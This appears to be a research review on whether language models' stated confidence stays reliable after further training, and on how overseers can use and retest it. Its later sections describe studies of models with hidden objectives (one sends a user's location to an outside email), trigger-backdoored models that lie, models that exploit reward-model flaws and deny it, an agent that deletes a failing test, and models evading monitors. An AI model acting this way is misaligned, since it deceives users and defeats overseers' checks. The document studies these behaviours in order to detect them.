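In the 70B chat model, a probe trained on all the types of truth and lying together did about as well on each type as the best specialised probe, so the information was still there. But steering along directions shared by all types slightly reduced the model's performance, while steering along directions specific to one type made it favour correct answers more. The general direction that is most convenient for probing may therefore not be one the model uses.

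This limits what refitting can do for a confidence probe. If researchers use only neutral trivia questions to refit the probe after preference training, it may rank answers to those questions well and still miss errors the model makes to please a user. A stated confidence that earlier training linked to the same signal could miss the same errors, even if the link is intact. The refitting data would need to include answers given under pressure from a user, and researchers would have to score those answers separately, because a good average on trivia could hide the failure.

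## Can the link be kept or restored?

Later training often damages a model's reports of confidence more than the information behind them, so developers can intervene at several points. They can strengthen the reports before reinforcement learning, keep scoring them during later training, limit how much that training changes the model, retrain the reports afterwards, or correct the reported numbers outside the model. Researchers have measured benefits at each of these points. But most of their experiments started with models that had no confidence training, and the few that started with confidence-trained models trained confidence again in the later stage.

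### Before reinforcement learning

Wang and colleagues developed CalibSFT, a supervised stage that prepares a model for reinforcement learning. It addresses saturation, where a model states high confidence in nearly all its answers. In the three models they sampled (Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo 3 7B), fewer than 5% of responses to mathematics problems stated a confidence below 0.5, and wrong answers had high confidence too.

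Reinforcement learning can only reward numbers that the model actually writes. Let πᵢ be the probability that the model writes confidence cᵢ after a given answer, and p the answer's chance of being right. Under a Brier reward, the expected reward for writing cᵢ is uᵢ = −p(1 − p) − (cᵢ − p)². If J is the average of this reward over all the numbers the model might write, the gradient on the logit ηᵢ of one number is

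∂J/∂ηᵢ = πᵢ · (uᵢ − J)

The gradient toward a number scales with how often the model already writes it. Suppose p is 0.3 and the model chooses between 0.95 and 0.30. If it writes 0.30 half the time, the gradient toward 0.30 is 0.106. If it writes 0.30 only 2% of the time, the gradient is 0.008, about 13 times smaller. The proof assumes that the logits for each answer can move independently, but in a real model an update on one answer also changes the reports on others. The proof therefore explains why a narrow distribution is slow to widen, but it doesn't show that the distribution can never widen.

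A second result shows how much worse a model must score if it keeps using a narrow range of numbers. If every number it uses is at least a distance d from p, its expected Brier score is at least p(1 − p) + d². In the example, a model that always writes 0.95 scores 0.63, while one that always writes 0.30 scores 0.21.

Wang and colleagues found this pattern after training Qwen3-8B with RLCR, which rewards both correctness and calibration. Accuracy was 39 points lower on MinervaMath than on the easier MATH-500, but mean confidence was only about 10 points lower. Three confidence values made up 68% of the model's reports on mathematics. During training with three methods, ECE improved while AUROC fell, and Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the models learned only to match average accuracy. The finished models did better than those training curves suggest. RLCR raised average AUROC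 on eight mathematics sets from 0.719 to 0.824, so a model that starts with a narrow distribution may still get better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

To widen the distribution, CalibSFT samples 50 responses to each training question and replaces the confidence in each one with

c* = λq + (1 − λ)z

Here q is the success rate on the question, z is 1 for a right response and 0 for a wrong one, and λ is 0.5. If the model solves a question 30% of the time, its right responses get a target of 0.65 and its wrong ones 0.15. The average target is 0.3 × 0.65 + 0.7 × 0.15 = 0.30, the same as the success rate. When λ is 0.5 or less, every right response gets a higher target than every wrong response, even across questions of different difficulty.

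Wang and colleagues prove that this mixture leaves p as the best single confidence for a question under any strictly proper scoring rule. But instead of such a rule, CalibSFT uses the ordinary token loss, which teaches a model to reproduce the distribution of targets. A model that can't tell its right responses from its wrong ones would learn to write 0.65 in 30% of cases and 0.15 in the rest. These average to the correct confidence of 0.3, but 0.65 is too high and 0.15 is too low.

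The second ingredient is balanced sampling. The model solves many questions always or never, so 61% of the raw targets are exactly 0 or 1. CalibSFT draws 349 examples for each of 100 target values. This cut the share of reports at the extremes from 76% to 14%. AUROC was slightly better without balancing (0.817 against 0.799), so the reason to balance is the variety it gives to later reinforcement learning. The paper doesn't test that benefit, since it has no reinforcement learning run from the unbalanced version.

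The finetuning trains the model on the confidence tokens in every response, but on the reasoning and answers only in correct responses, so that it doesn't learn to imitate its mistakes. Training on the confidence tokens alone lowered accuracy from 59.3% to 43.6%, a clear case of confidence training changing the answers through shared weights.

The table gives averages over eight mathematics sets and eight sets on other subjects.

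| Training of Qwen3-8B | Accuracy, maths | ECE, maths | AUROC, maths | ECE, other | AUROC, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 0.344 | 0.719 | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| RLVR (correctness only) | 64.2% | 0.315 | 0.732 | 0.515 | 0.642 |
| CalibSFT | 58.5% | 0.142 | 0.799 | 0.255 | 0.612 |
| RLCR | 65.3% | 0.145 | 0.824 | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67.2% | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.182 | 0.713 |

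On MinervaMath, CalibSFT lowered the ECE after RLCR from 0.231 to 0.120 and raised AUROC from 0.616 to 0.730. With DCPO, which rewards confidence and reasoning separately, ECE fell from 0.291 to 0.088. Across five reinforcement learning methods and 16 question sets, ECE fell in 61 of 80 cases. Some of the exceptions were still improvements. On the reading-comprehension set DROP, DCPO's ECE rose from 0.023 to 0.136, but its AUROC rose from 0.593 to 0.759. The original model had written numbers close to its average accuracy for both right and wrong answers, which keeps ECE low but does little to distinguish between them.

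All five methods themselves train confidence, so these results show only that a good starting distribution helps further confidence training. They don't show whether the effects of CalibSFT survive later training that doesn't target confidence, because no model was trained with CalibSFT and then with a reward for correctness alone. The Rewarding Doubt runs included RLVR, but it came before CalibSFT.

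The RLVR row gives some idea of what happens to an untrained confidence report when later training ignores it. AUROC hardly changed, whereas Ma and colleagues saw it fall close to chance after GRPO on the same base model, Qwen3-8B. RLVR therefore does not consistently push AUROC toward chance, even in that model. The results may differ because Wang and colleagues turned on the model's thinking mode, which let it reason at length before answering.

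CalibSFT's finetuning took 8.8 GPU-hours, 6.9% of the 127.3 needed for RLCR. Sampling the responses took about 147 more, so the first use takes more compute than the RLCR run. Other runs on the same model can reuse the responses, and sampling ten per question instead of 50 reduces the sampling time to about 32 GPU-hours.

### Scoring confidence during later training

The most direct way to protect the link is to keep a confidence target in every later stage. RLCR does this in reinforcement learning and CaOPD does it in distillation. The best evidence that this works on a link trained earlier comes from the CalibSFT results, where RLCR raised the CalibSFT model's AUROC from 0.799 to 0.863 on mathematics and from 0.612 to 0.713 on other subjects. This approach requires a way to check answers in each stage, which is easy in mathematics and hard in a stage that teaches style or summarization.

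Researchers disagree about whether it also lowers accuracy. Ma and colleagues argue that it must, because the gradients for accuracy and calibration oppose each other in an overconfident model, though their proof treats the accuracy that confidence should match as constant. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* reports that accuracy and calibration improved together in mathematics and code. The next table compares accuracy after training with a reward for correctness alone and after training with the RLCR reward, z − λ(c − z)², where λ is 1 unless stated.

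| Experiment | Correctness only | Calibration also rewarded |
|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, HotpotQA variant | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Ma and colleagues, five maths sets | 57.4% | 56.5% |
| Ma and colleagues, AIME 2024 | 40.0% | 32.8% |
| Xuan and colleagues, NQ with search | 43.1% | 22.3% |
| Xuan and colleagues, NQ with search, λ = 1/3 | 43.1% | 44.5% |
| Wang and colleagues, eight maths sets | 64.2% | 65.3% |
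| Wang and colleagues, AIME 2024 | 52.9% | 59.5% |
| Wang and colleagues, eight other sets | 43.9% | 44.0% |

Accuracy averaged over several test sets differs by about a point in either direction. In three repeated RLCR runs by Wang and colleagues, accuracy on mathematics had a standard deviation of 0.66 points, so differences of this size mean little. In two studies of the same base model, accuracy on AIME 2024 fell by about seven points in the first and rose by about seven in the second, where it accounts for about 70% of the average gain on mathematics. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so neither result is good evidence of a general loss or gain in accuracy.

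The large loss on NQ is different, because at λ = 1 the reward gives the model little reason to attempt hard questions. If the model states its true chance of success p, its expected reward is p − λp(1 − p). The gain from raising p slightly is the slope of this expression:

1 − λ + 2λp

A reward for correctness alone has a slope of 1 everywhere. With λ = 1, the slope is 0.2 on a question the model gets right 10% of the time and 1.8 on one it gets right 90% of the time. With λ = 1/3, the slope at 10% rises to 0.73, and the loss on NQ disappeared. These slopes are only a guide, since GRPO rescales the rewards within each question.

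*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) studies the extreme case, in which the reward encourages a model to answer wrongly so that its confidence will be calibrated. The paper calls this confidence reward hacking, shows that it can arise on practical datasets, and gives conditions on the rewards for right and wrong answers that rule it out. RLCR's reward never favours a wrong answer over a right one at the same confidence, but its slope vanishes as p approaches zero, so the incentive to answer correctly is weak when p is small.

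The training method can also reduce the conflict. CREDO, the method in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, reads confidence from the relative probability of two reserved tokens and fits it to correctness by regression. The calibration loss then has a direct gradient and doesn't depend on which number the model sampled. CREDO also weights each training response by the gap between its confidence and its outcome, so that confidence helps the model learn to answer. But this confidence is a token probability, so a user who sees only text can't read it.

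The evidence therefore suggests that the harm depends on how the reward is designed, and that the risk is greatest on questions the model rarely gets right. Wang and colleagues may have avoided some of this harm because their RLCR runs dropped questions on which the model's attempts in a batch were all right or all wrong, including the hardest questions.

### Limiting how far the model moves

Someone who finetunes a model on their own documents may have no means of scoring confidence. They can still choose a training schedule that disturbs the model less. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* proposes one called FINCH. Its theory bounds how much the loss on old tasks can rise in one training step, where η is the learning rate, L is the loss on the current batch, and C₁ and C₂ are constants:

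rise in old-task loss ≤ C₁ · η · √L + C₂ · η² · L

To keep the first term constant, FINCH sets the learning rate to κ/√L, where κ is a constant the developer chooses. The rate starts low, when the loss on the new material is high, and rises as the loss falls. A drop in loss from 4 to 0.25 quadruples the rate. In practice, FINCH uses a moving average of the loss and caps the rate.

The proof bounds the change in the probability of any output on any input, so it covers confidence tokens too. This is limited reassurance, because the constants are unknown and the total bound grows with the number of training steps. The proof also assumes simple gradient descent, while the experiments used the AdamW optimizer.

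In the experiments, Qwen3-4B learned facts about invented authors and was then prompted for a confidence from 0 to 100 on TruthfulQA. Ordinary finetuning raised the Brier score by 14.7 points, while FINCH raised it by 9.1 with almost the same accuracy on the new facts (83.3%, against 83.5% for ordinary finetuning). Low-rank adapters did not reduce the rise, which was 14.9 points. Masking tokens that were difficult for the model limited the rise to 1.9 points, but the model learned almost none of the new facts.

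Much of FINCH's advantage may come from more accurate answers. Ordinary finetuning lowered TruthfulQA accuracy by 13.9 points, and FINCH lowered it by only 2.6. If a model always stated a confidence of 0.9, those losses alone would raise its Brier score by 11.1 and 2.1 points. That would leave an increase of 3.6 points for ordinary finetuning and 7.0 for FINCH, so FINCH might have preserved the confidence reports no better, or even worse. This is only an illustration, since the real confidences varied and the accuracy figures come from a separate multiple-choice test. Settling the matter would require AUROC, or confidence on questions whose answers didn't change. The study also began with a model that had not been specially trained to report its confidence.

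FINCH needs no old data and adds almost no computation beyond a search for the base learning rate. That makes it an easy precaution for a trained link, but it doesn't replace measuring the link afterwards.

### Retraining after reinforcement learning

If a later stage has already weakened the reports, a developer can train them again at the end. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, propose supervised finetuning after reinforcement learning. Their confidence is a token probability. For questions with fixed options, it is the probability of the chosen option as a share of the total for all options. For open questions, they ask the model whether its answer is correct and compute

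confidence = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

Their theory is that supervised finetuning matches probabilities to frequencies in the data, while reinforcement learning concentrates them on whatever earns the most reward. The yes-or-no question makes the difference easy to see. Suppose a share p of similar answers is right and the model says "Yes" with probability π. The supervised loss is −p log π − (1 − p) log(1 − π), which is lowest at π = p. A reward of 1 for a correct verdict has the average

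πp + (1 − π)(1 − p)

This is linear in π, so the best policy is to always say "Yes" when p is above 0.5 and never say it when p is below 0.5.

The experiment fits this closely. Xie and colleagues sorted TriviaQA answers into ten groups by confidence. After GRPO, a group with 44% accuracy had a mean confidence of 0.01, and the next group, with 67% accuracy, had 0.96. After supervised finetuning, the corresponding groups had 44% accuracy with a confidence of 0.46, and 64% accuracy with a confidence of 0.64.

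They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, whose original training had ended with reinforcement learning, in three ways on the same 35,000 examples. For open questions, the supervised version used self-distillation, here meaning finetuning on the model's own right answers, without a teacher that sees the solution. The data also included right and wrong answers, each with the matching "Yes" or "No". Self-distillation protected accuracy. On school mathematics, finetuning on the dataset's own solutions lowered accuracy from 92.5% to 83.1%, while finetuning on the model's solutions raised it to 94.6%. These figures are averages over seven tasks.

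| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised, with self-distillation | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

The rise in AUROC shows that finetuning did more than rescale the probabilities. It also made them usable for controlling how often a system searches for documents, when the system searches only if confidence is below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the original model's search rate only from 25% to 31%, but increased the finetuned model's from 2% to 84%.

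Xie and colleagues describe this as restoring calibration, but they didn't measure the model before its reinforcement learning, so they can't show that it regained something it had lost. No one had trained its confidence earlier either. The finetuned model was trained and tested on the same seven tasks, so the results don't show how well the repair carries over to new subjects. The comparison with GRPO shows the harm done by a poor confidence reward, not what happens when later training ignores confidence, because the reward covered the yes-or-no verdicts directly.

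Wang and colleagues used Rewarding Doubt to train Qwen3-8B's stated numerical confidence after RLVR. On mathematics, this lowered ECE from 0.315 to 0.169 and raised AUROC from 0.732 to 0.811. Adding CalibSFT before Rewarding Doubt gave an ECE of 0.143 and an AUROC of 0.870. On subjects outside the training data, AUROC rose from 0.642 to 0.699 with Rewarding Doubt alone and to 0.739 with both steps. A model can therefore learn to give useful confidence reports after RLVR, whether or not it gave them before. The remaining risk is that retraining, which changes the shared weights again, could harm the other abilities that the later stages were meant to add.

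### Correcting the report as the model writes it

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating Overconfidence Without Sacrificing Confidence*, intervene while the model writes its confidence, without changing its weights. The model solves a mathematics problem, then writes "yes" or "no" to indicate whether it is confident. Qwen3-4B-Instruct wrote "yes" on 97.5% of the problems. A uniform correction would lower confidence in both right and wrong answers, so they intervene only when a probe detects a likely error.

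The probe reads the hidden state at layer 18, between the answer and the confidence value. It estimates the probability s that a confident answer is wrong. If s is below 0.5, nothing changes. Otherwise, the method rescales the output z of each attention head in layers 19 to 22:

z′ = (1 + (g − 1) · s) · z

Li and colleagues learned a separate scale g for each of the 128 heads from examples of right and wrong "yes" reports. The training pushed wrong reports toward "no" and penalized large drops in confidence in right ones. The intervention happens after the answer is complete, so it can't change the answer.

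The method changed 82.2% of wrong "yes" reports to "no" when applied at the last token before the confidence value, but it also changed 10.8% of right ones. ECE, computed from the probability of "yes", fell from 0.219 to 0.117, and AUROC rose from 0.665 to 0.903. When applied at the five preceding tokens together, the method changed 63.3% of wrong reports and only 5.1% of right ones, and ECE was 0.092. If 75 of 100 "yes" reports were right, the first setting would leave 71 "yes" reports, 94% of them right, and the second would leave 80, 89% of them right.

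Ordinary steering, which adds a single direction to the hidden state, changed almost no reports. The method was weaker on Gemma3-4B, where the last-token version corrected 52.5% of wrong reports and the five-token version corrected 9.5%. The probe also separated right from wrong answers less well in that model.

The experiment used models without earlier confidence training and applied no later training. A developer who fitted the probe and scales before another training stage would probably need to refit both, because frozen probes near the point where a model responds often fail after finetuning. Refitting requires new correctness labels and access to the hidden states, and a developer who has both could also show the probe's score directly to the user. Li and colleagues don't compare their method with this simpler option, so it isn't clear what passing the information back through the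 model adds, apart from keeping the written report consistent with the probe.

### Recalibrating outside the model

The cheapest repair leaves the model as it is and updates the rule for interpreting its scores. Shihab and colleagues tested this by refitting the cut-off for their sets of candidate answers. In conformal prediction, the method behind these sets, each candidate answer y to a question x gets the score

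s(x, y) = −log p(y | x)

A low score means the model rates the answer as likely. The user takes some labelled questions that played no part in training and sorts the scores of their true answers. For 200 questions and a target of 90%, the conformal threshold is the 181st smallest score. The prediction set for a new question contains every candidate answer whose score is at or below this threshold. Coverage, the share of questions whose prediction set contains the true answer, is at least 90% on average if the new questions resemble the labelled ones and the model hasn't changed since the user set the threshold.

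Finetuning breaks the second condition. A threshold of 2.3 includes in the set every answer with a probability of at least 10%. If finetuning makes the model's probabilities more extreme, a correct answer that the model ranks second may drop from 15% to 5% and be excluded, even though the model's first choice, and therefore its accuracy, stays the same.

With the old thresholds, coverage fell by an average of 20.6 points across five models and seven kinds of classification sequence, while accuracy fell by 5.4 points. In the most extreme case, a Llama-3 8B model's coverage fell from 92% to 61% while its accuracy changed by no more than three points. In Pythia-1.4B, shifts in the distribution of scores explained 89% of the variation in coverage changes, and changes in accuracy explained 18%.

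Coverage doesn't always decline steadily. In the one Pythia run with full figures, average coverage dropped from 90% to 67% after the first task but was 93% after the sixth. This is hard to reconcile with the reported average loss of 15 points for this model and sequence, so the size of the effect is less certain than its existence.

Methods that preserve old abilities didn't keep the thresholds' coverage from falling. On a mixed sequence with Llama-3 8B, replaying 5% of old training examples reduced the loss of accuracy from 8.3 points to 1.7, but coverage still fell by 22.8 points, compared with 33.1 without replay. Refitting a single threshold for all tasks left a coverage loss of 5.6 points, because it guarantees coverage only on the mixture. Refitting a separate threshold for each task cut the average coverage loss across all the classification sequences to about 1.5 points, with no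 further training of the model.

These scores are label probabilities, and the models had no trained confidence reports, but the same idea applies to stated confidence. After each update, a user can ask the model 200 labelled questions and record how often it is right at each stated confidence level. If answers marked "90%" are now right 70% of the time, the user can treat a stated 90% as 70%. The 200 labels are split among the confidence levels, however, so each estimate is imprecise. With 40 answers at one level and a true accuracy of 70%, the standard error is about seven percentage points.

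Such a repair can't restore lost discrimination, because no conversion can separate two answers with the same confidence score. Prediction sets can mask this loss because they maintain their coverage by including more options. If the scores gave no information about which of four options was right, a set would need 3.6 options on average to reach 90% coverage. Shihab and colleagues report no set sizes, so their results don't show how much the sets grew.

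## How far can overseers rely on these reports after a model has been trained further?

Overseers can use stated confidence to decide which answers a person needs to check. In a hypothetical example, a company accepts any answer with a stated confidence of 0.9 or above, and reviewers check and correct the rest. Of 1,000 answers, 200 are wrong. The company accepts 600, including 30 of the wrong ones, and the reviewers correct the other 170.

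The developer then trains the model further, and only 150 answers in 1,000 are now wrong. But the model now states high confidence in almost every answer, so the rule accepts 980 of them. If stated confidence is no longer related to correctness, 15% of those 980 answers are wrong. About 147 errors pass, and the reviewers catch the other three.

The table adds the standard metrics, on the assumption that the original model wrote 0.95 on the accepted answers and 0.575 on the rest, matching its accuracy in each group. The later model writes 0.9 on the accepted answers and 0.8 on the other 20.

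| | Before later training | After later training |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 200 | 150 |
| Accepted answers | 600 | 980 |
| Errors that pass | 30 | 147 |
| Error rate among accepted answers | 5% | 15% |
| ECE | 0 | 0.05 |
| Brier score | 0.126 | 0.130 |
| AUROC | 0.78 | 0.50 |

Nearly five times as many errors reach users, even though accuracy went up. Of the three metrics, only AUROC clearly shows this problem. The Brier score hardly changes because the gain in accuracy offsets most of the lost discrimination, and the ECE of 0.05 is better than that of most trained models in earlier sections.

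The company's records would look encouraging. Reviewers have 20 answers to check instead of 400, and the error rate among those answers has dropped from 42.5% to 15%. If the rule had accepted the same shares of right and wrong answers as before, only 22 or 23 errors would have passed. Raising the threshold doesn't help, since the accepted answers all have the same reported confidence. To bring the number of passed errors back to 30, the company would have to review 800 randomly chosen answers, twice as many as for the weaker model.

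### Retesting after every round of training

Ordinary review can't reveal this failure, because reviewers see only the answers that the rule rejects. An overseer also has to check a random sample of accepted answers. In a sample of 200, the number of errors would rise from about 10 to about 30, which is far more than chance would explain. In a sample of 50, it would rise from two or three to seven or eight, which the overseer could easily dismiss as noise. An overseer with a stricter standard needs a larger sample, because even 300 accepted answers with no errors would show only that the true error rate is probably below 1%.

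The share of accepted answers gives an earlier warning and needs no labels. A jump from 60% to 98% is hard to explain by a five-point rise in accuracy. Such a jump is a good reason to suspend the rule until labelled results are available, though it doesn't prove that the confidence reports have become less reliable, since a better model should report high confidence more often.

The labelled questions should be new each time, because the later training data may contain the old ones. Running both versions of the model on the same new questions allows a direct comparison. Customers who use a model through a text interface may not know when the developer has updated it, so they would need to retest on a schedule.

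The overseer should report calibration and discrimination separately because they call for different responses. If only the calibration is out of date, a new conversion or threshold is enough, but if confidence no longer separates right answers from wrong ones, the overseer should stop using the rule. Discrimination becomes harder to measure as models improve, because the precision of AUROC depends heavily on the number of errors. With 200 questions and 85% accuracy there are only 30 errors, and an AUROC of 0.78 has a standard error of about 0.04. That is precise enough to detect a fall to 0.5 but not a fall to 0.72.

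The test questions should also come from the domain where the company will use the reports. The confidence that Yax and colleagues trained had an average correlation of 0.73 with accuracy on held-out test questions, compared with 0.04 for the confidence that untrained models stated in words. Part of the difference may come from the format, since the trained confidence came from a linear layer rather than from words. They also found that on unfamiliar subjects, trained confidence follows the model's consistency more than its accuracy. A law firm therefore learns little from a good score on trivia. It should test the model on its own kind of documents, with the prompt and tools its staff use, since changing the prompt or tools can shift stated confidence without any training.

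Finally, overseers who can read the model's hidden states can compare its stated confidence with a probe. Finetuning often makes an old probe unreliable, so the overseer should refit it on some of the new labelled questions and test both the probe and the stated confidence on the others. If the probe still separates right from wrong answers and the stated confidence doesn't, the developer can try to retrain the report, and the overseer can use the probe in the meantime. If neither works, the company should go back to reviewing answers regardless of confidence.

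### Calibration as a standard criterion

Much of this testing would be easier for the developer than for each customer. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Every report gave results on dozens of benchmarks but omitted calibration. OpenAI had reported how RLHF affected GPT-4's calibration, but later releases didn't continue the practice.

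They want every benchmark result to come with a calibration score, leaderboards to add a column for it, and peer reviewers to treat its absence as a gap in method. They argue that this would take little extra work, because most benchmarks already produce the correctness labels that calibration metrics need. They also argue that current practice harms research itself, because researchers use models to grade other models, generate training data and choose which examples to label, and all of these uses depend on the models' confidence, which few people check.

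Kalai and colleagues propose changing how benchmarks are scored. Most benchmarks give zero both for a wrong answer and for "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Penalizing confident errors would remove the incentive to guess.

The proposal's weak point is its choice of metric. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* treats AUROC as less useful in deployment than calibration because AUROC measures only ranking. But for a company with a review rule, ranking determines how many errors get through. A developer could also satisfy a standard based on ECE by training a model to state its average accuracy on every answer. A useful standard would require both calibration and ranking scores, as well as fixed wording for the confidence request, since stated confidence is sensitive to phrasing.

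Developers could also publish these scores for the checkpoint at the end of each training stage. That would take little more work than testing the final model, and it would show at which stage a trained link weakens.

### Answers that overseers can't check

Retesting requires correctness labels, which are easy to get for multiple-choice questions but hard for research plans or long summaries. Many responses may be acceptable, or a response may be only partly wrong, and researchers have not agreed on how to define correctness or confidence in such cases. Low confidence can also mean that the question is ambiguous, in which case the user should clarify it instead of looking for more evidence.

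These reports are also harder to rely on when agents carry out long tasks. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* cites evidence that advanced models can take some actions with very low probability, which standard calibration metrics don't detect. An average over a few hundred test questions gives little information about a harmful action that occurs once in 100,000 steps.

Stated confidence would be most valuable on questions too hard for overseers to check, but overseers can validate it only on questions whose answers they can check. If stated confidence follows how consistently the model answers, as in Yax and colleagues' results, it can be high on hard questions where the model keeps giving the same wrong answer. Probes are no easier to validate on questions overseers can't check, since researchers train and test them with correctness labels too.

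Overseers can check some of these reports by using forecasts, whose answers arrive later, or by paying specialists to settle a small sample of hard questions. Both methods work only if someone can eventually establish the correct answer. If specialists checked 60 answers that the model had marked 0.9 and found 12 wrong, the overseer would know that 0.9 was too high, even without labels for the other answers.

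### Confidence and conduct

A coding agent that deletes a failing test can state with 97% confidence that the remaining tests will pass, and it will probably be right. Its confidence report is accurate but doesn't reveal the deletion. Calibration concerns the correctness of an answer, so an overseer who wants to know whether a model has cheated or misled someone needs a different report.

Each kind of report can still help overseers interpret the other. In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate each answer on belief (how likely it is to be factually correct) and commitment (how firmly the model could defend it if challenged). On a set of ethical scenarios, instructing Qwen3-32B to give a false answer instead of a correct one lowered its stated belief by 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1, and lowered its commitment by less. In a blind comparison of deceptive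 answers, people said they would be more likely to follow the one with higher commitment in 78% of cases.

Low belief distinguished deceptive responses from others well, with an AUROC of up to 0.99 when the prompt had asked for falsehoods and up to 0.89 when it hadn't. An ordinary confidence request doesn't distinguish belief from commitment. Kumaran found that stated confidence follows commitment more closely than correctness, which suggests that the answer may mostly reflect commitment. An overseer looking for deception should therefore ask for belief explicitly.

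Asad and colleagues also trained Qwen3-32B further, on nearly 22,000 examples of unethical choices that contained no confidence reports. The model's reported commitment to deceptive answers could rise without a matching rise in its reported belief. Training without confidence reports can therefore change one kind of report more than another. They had not trained the model to give either report beforehand, so this doesn't test whether trained reports survive later training.

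Training models to give false answers did more damage to low reported belief as a warning sign. Asad and colleagues tested models that other researchers had trained to answer yes-or-no questions wrongly whenever the message contained a trigger, such as a morning timestamp. Some of these models reported high belief in their false answers. Low reported belief can reveal that a model has the correct answer but is giving a false one, unless the model has also learned to report the false answer as true.

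### Models trained to report what they did

Several groups have trained models to report on their own conduct. In 2025, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI introduced confessions, which are reports that a model writes after its main answer. *Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) explains that honesty in the confession is rewarded separately from the task, so admitting a fault doesn't reduce the score for the answer. It also reports that the confessions rarely missed misbehaviour.

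In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) used simpler training data, finetuning GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations about school-level facts. The assistant gives a wrong answer in half of the conversations, and in all of them it then says truthfully whether its answer was right. They call this self-report finetuning.

They tested the model on four long tasks in which the system prompt contained a hidden objective and an instruction to keep it secret. One objective was to send a user's location to an outside email address. Afterwards they asked the model whether it had a hidden objective. They scored its answers with F1, which is 1 when the model admits every hidden objective and never invents one. The finetuned model scored 0.98, while the original model always denied having a hidden objective and scored 0. Further questions recovered between 28% and 100% of the details of the objective,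 depending on the task.

Finetuning changed what the model disclosed but didn't significantly change how often it achieved the hidden objective. It also made the model less likely to follow system prompts in general. When a user's instruction conflicted with the system prompt, the model followed the system prompt 61% of the time, down from 72%. Some of the disclosures may therefore reflect a weaker tendency to follow the secrecy instruction, although Li and colleagues doubt this is the main cause. The objectives also came from the prompt, and a model might be less able to describe one it had acquired in training.

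In one of their control experiments, they trained the model only on the conversations' first answers, many of them false, and left out the admissions. Its accuracy at saying whether an answer had been true was then 72% instead of 99%, where guessing would give 50%. Training on answers alone had damaged these reports, even though the training data contained no such reports. However, the training deliberately taught the model to give false answers, so ordinary later training may do less harm.

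Confessions and self-report finetuning change the same weights that the model uses for its other work. Dietz and colleagues warn that honesty training could therefore affect performance. By the same reasoning, later task training could affect honesty. Dietz and colleagues put the reporter in an adapter that they switch off while the model answers and switch on to review the answer.

Researchers tested a reporting adapter on a version of Llama-3.3-70B that others had trained to exploit invented flaws in a reward model and to deny doing so. Without the adapter, the model's answers never disclosed this. With the adapter, it flagged 96.6% of the responses that exploited a flaw and correctly cleared 95.3% of those that didn't. An ordinary Llama model reviewing the same responses flagged only 46.1%. The adapter was added after the model had been trained to conceal its behaviour, so the result shows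 that overseers can add reporting to such a model. To test whether reporting survives later training, researchers would have to train the adapter first and then attach it, unchanged, to a later version of the model.

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes a more general reporter, an "observer" role added to Qwen3.6-27B alongside the user and the assistant. The observer shares the assistant's weights and answers questions about what the assistant will do or has done. Supervised finetuning teaches it to predict the assistant's behaviour and to infer hidden instructions from a response. Reinforcement learning then lets it reason before answering and rewards predictions that match the assistant's sampled behaviour, using a Brier score for one type of question. On-policy distillation steps in both stages keep the assistant close to its original behaviour.

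On five kinds of test, including sycophancy, lying under pressure and cheating on coding tasks, the methods had these average AUROCs.

| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 |
| Assistant after honesty training | 0.864 |
| Separate model reading the transcript | 0.828 |
| Activation oracle (a model trained to answer questions about hidden states) | 0.796 |
| Asking the original assistant | 0.776 |

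Two larger models trained on the same observer data reached AUROCs of only 0.684 and 0.647, which suggests that sharing the assistant's weights helps. But the observer's 0.907 comes from the token probabilities of its answer. When it reasoned and wrote a percentage instead, its AUROC was 0.823, about the same as a separate transcript monitor's (0.822). The observer loses some of its information about the assistant when it has to write a single number, as in the confidence studies that read token probabilities.

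The observer's training also changed the assistant's behaviour, though the distillation steps kept the change small. The observer still performed well on transcripts from the changed assistant, with an AUROC of 0.899. However, the experiments included no separate later round of training, and some of the tests were small, with only 40 cases of coding behaviour.

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* advises developers not to train the assistant on the observer's reports, because the assistant could learn to evade the observer. Stated confidence carries a similar risk. If the company in the review example penalized its model for every answer sent to a reviewer, the model could avoid the penalty by stating a confidence of 0.9. Rewarding the model for how well its stated confidence matches independent correctness labels doesn't create this incentive.

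Reports about conduct can also be false alarms. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) describes a control model that had learned from a harmless teacher but, when questioned, "confessed" to specific, worrying goals about increasing user engagement and collecting data. These goals matched no behaviour that the researchers had implanted, and their details depended largely on how the question was worded. Tests of confessions therefore need to include models with nothing to confess, just as tests of confidence need both right and wrong answers.

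### Reports trained alongside other behaviour

The closest thing to a test of whether self-reports survive later training looked at explanations rather than confidence. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to say how its answer would change if part of the prompt, such as a hint, were removed. The training labels described the original model's behaviour, and the model drifted somewhat from that behaviour despite a penalty meant to keep it close. Where the old labels and the new behaviour disagreed, the explanations matched the new behaviour in 79% and 82% of cases on two sycophancy tasks and in 63% on a refusal task. Without the penalty, the explanations matched the old labels better than the model's current behaviour.

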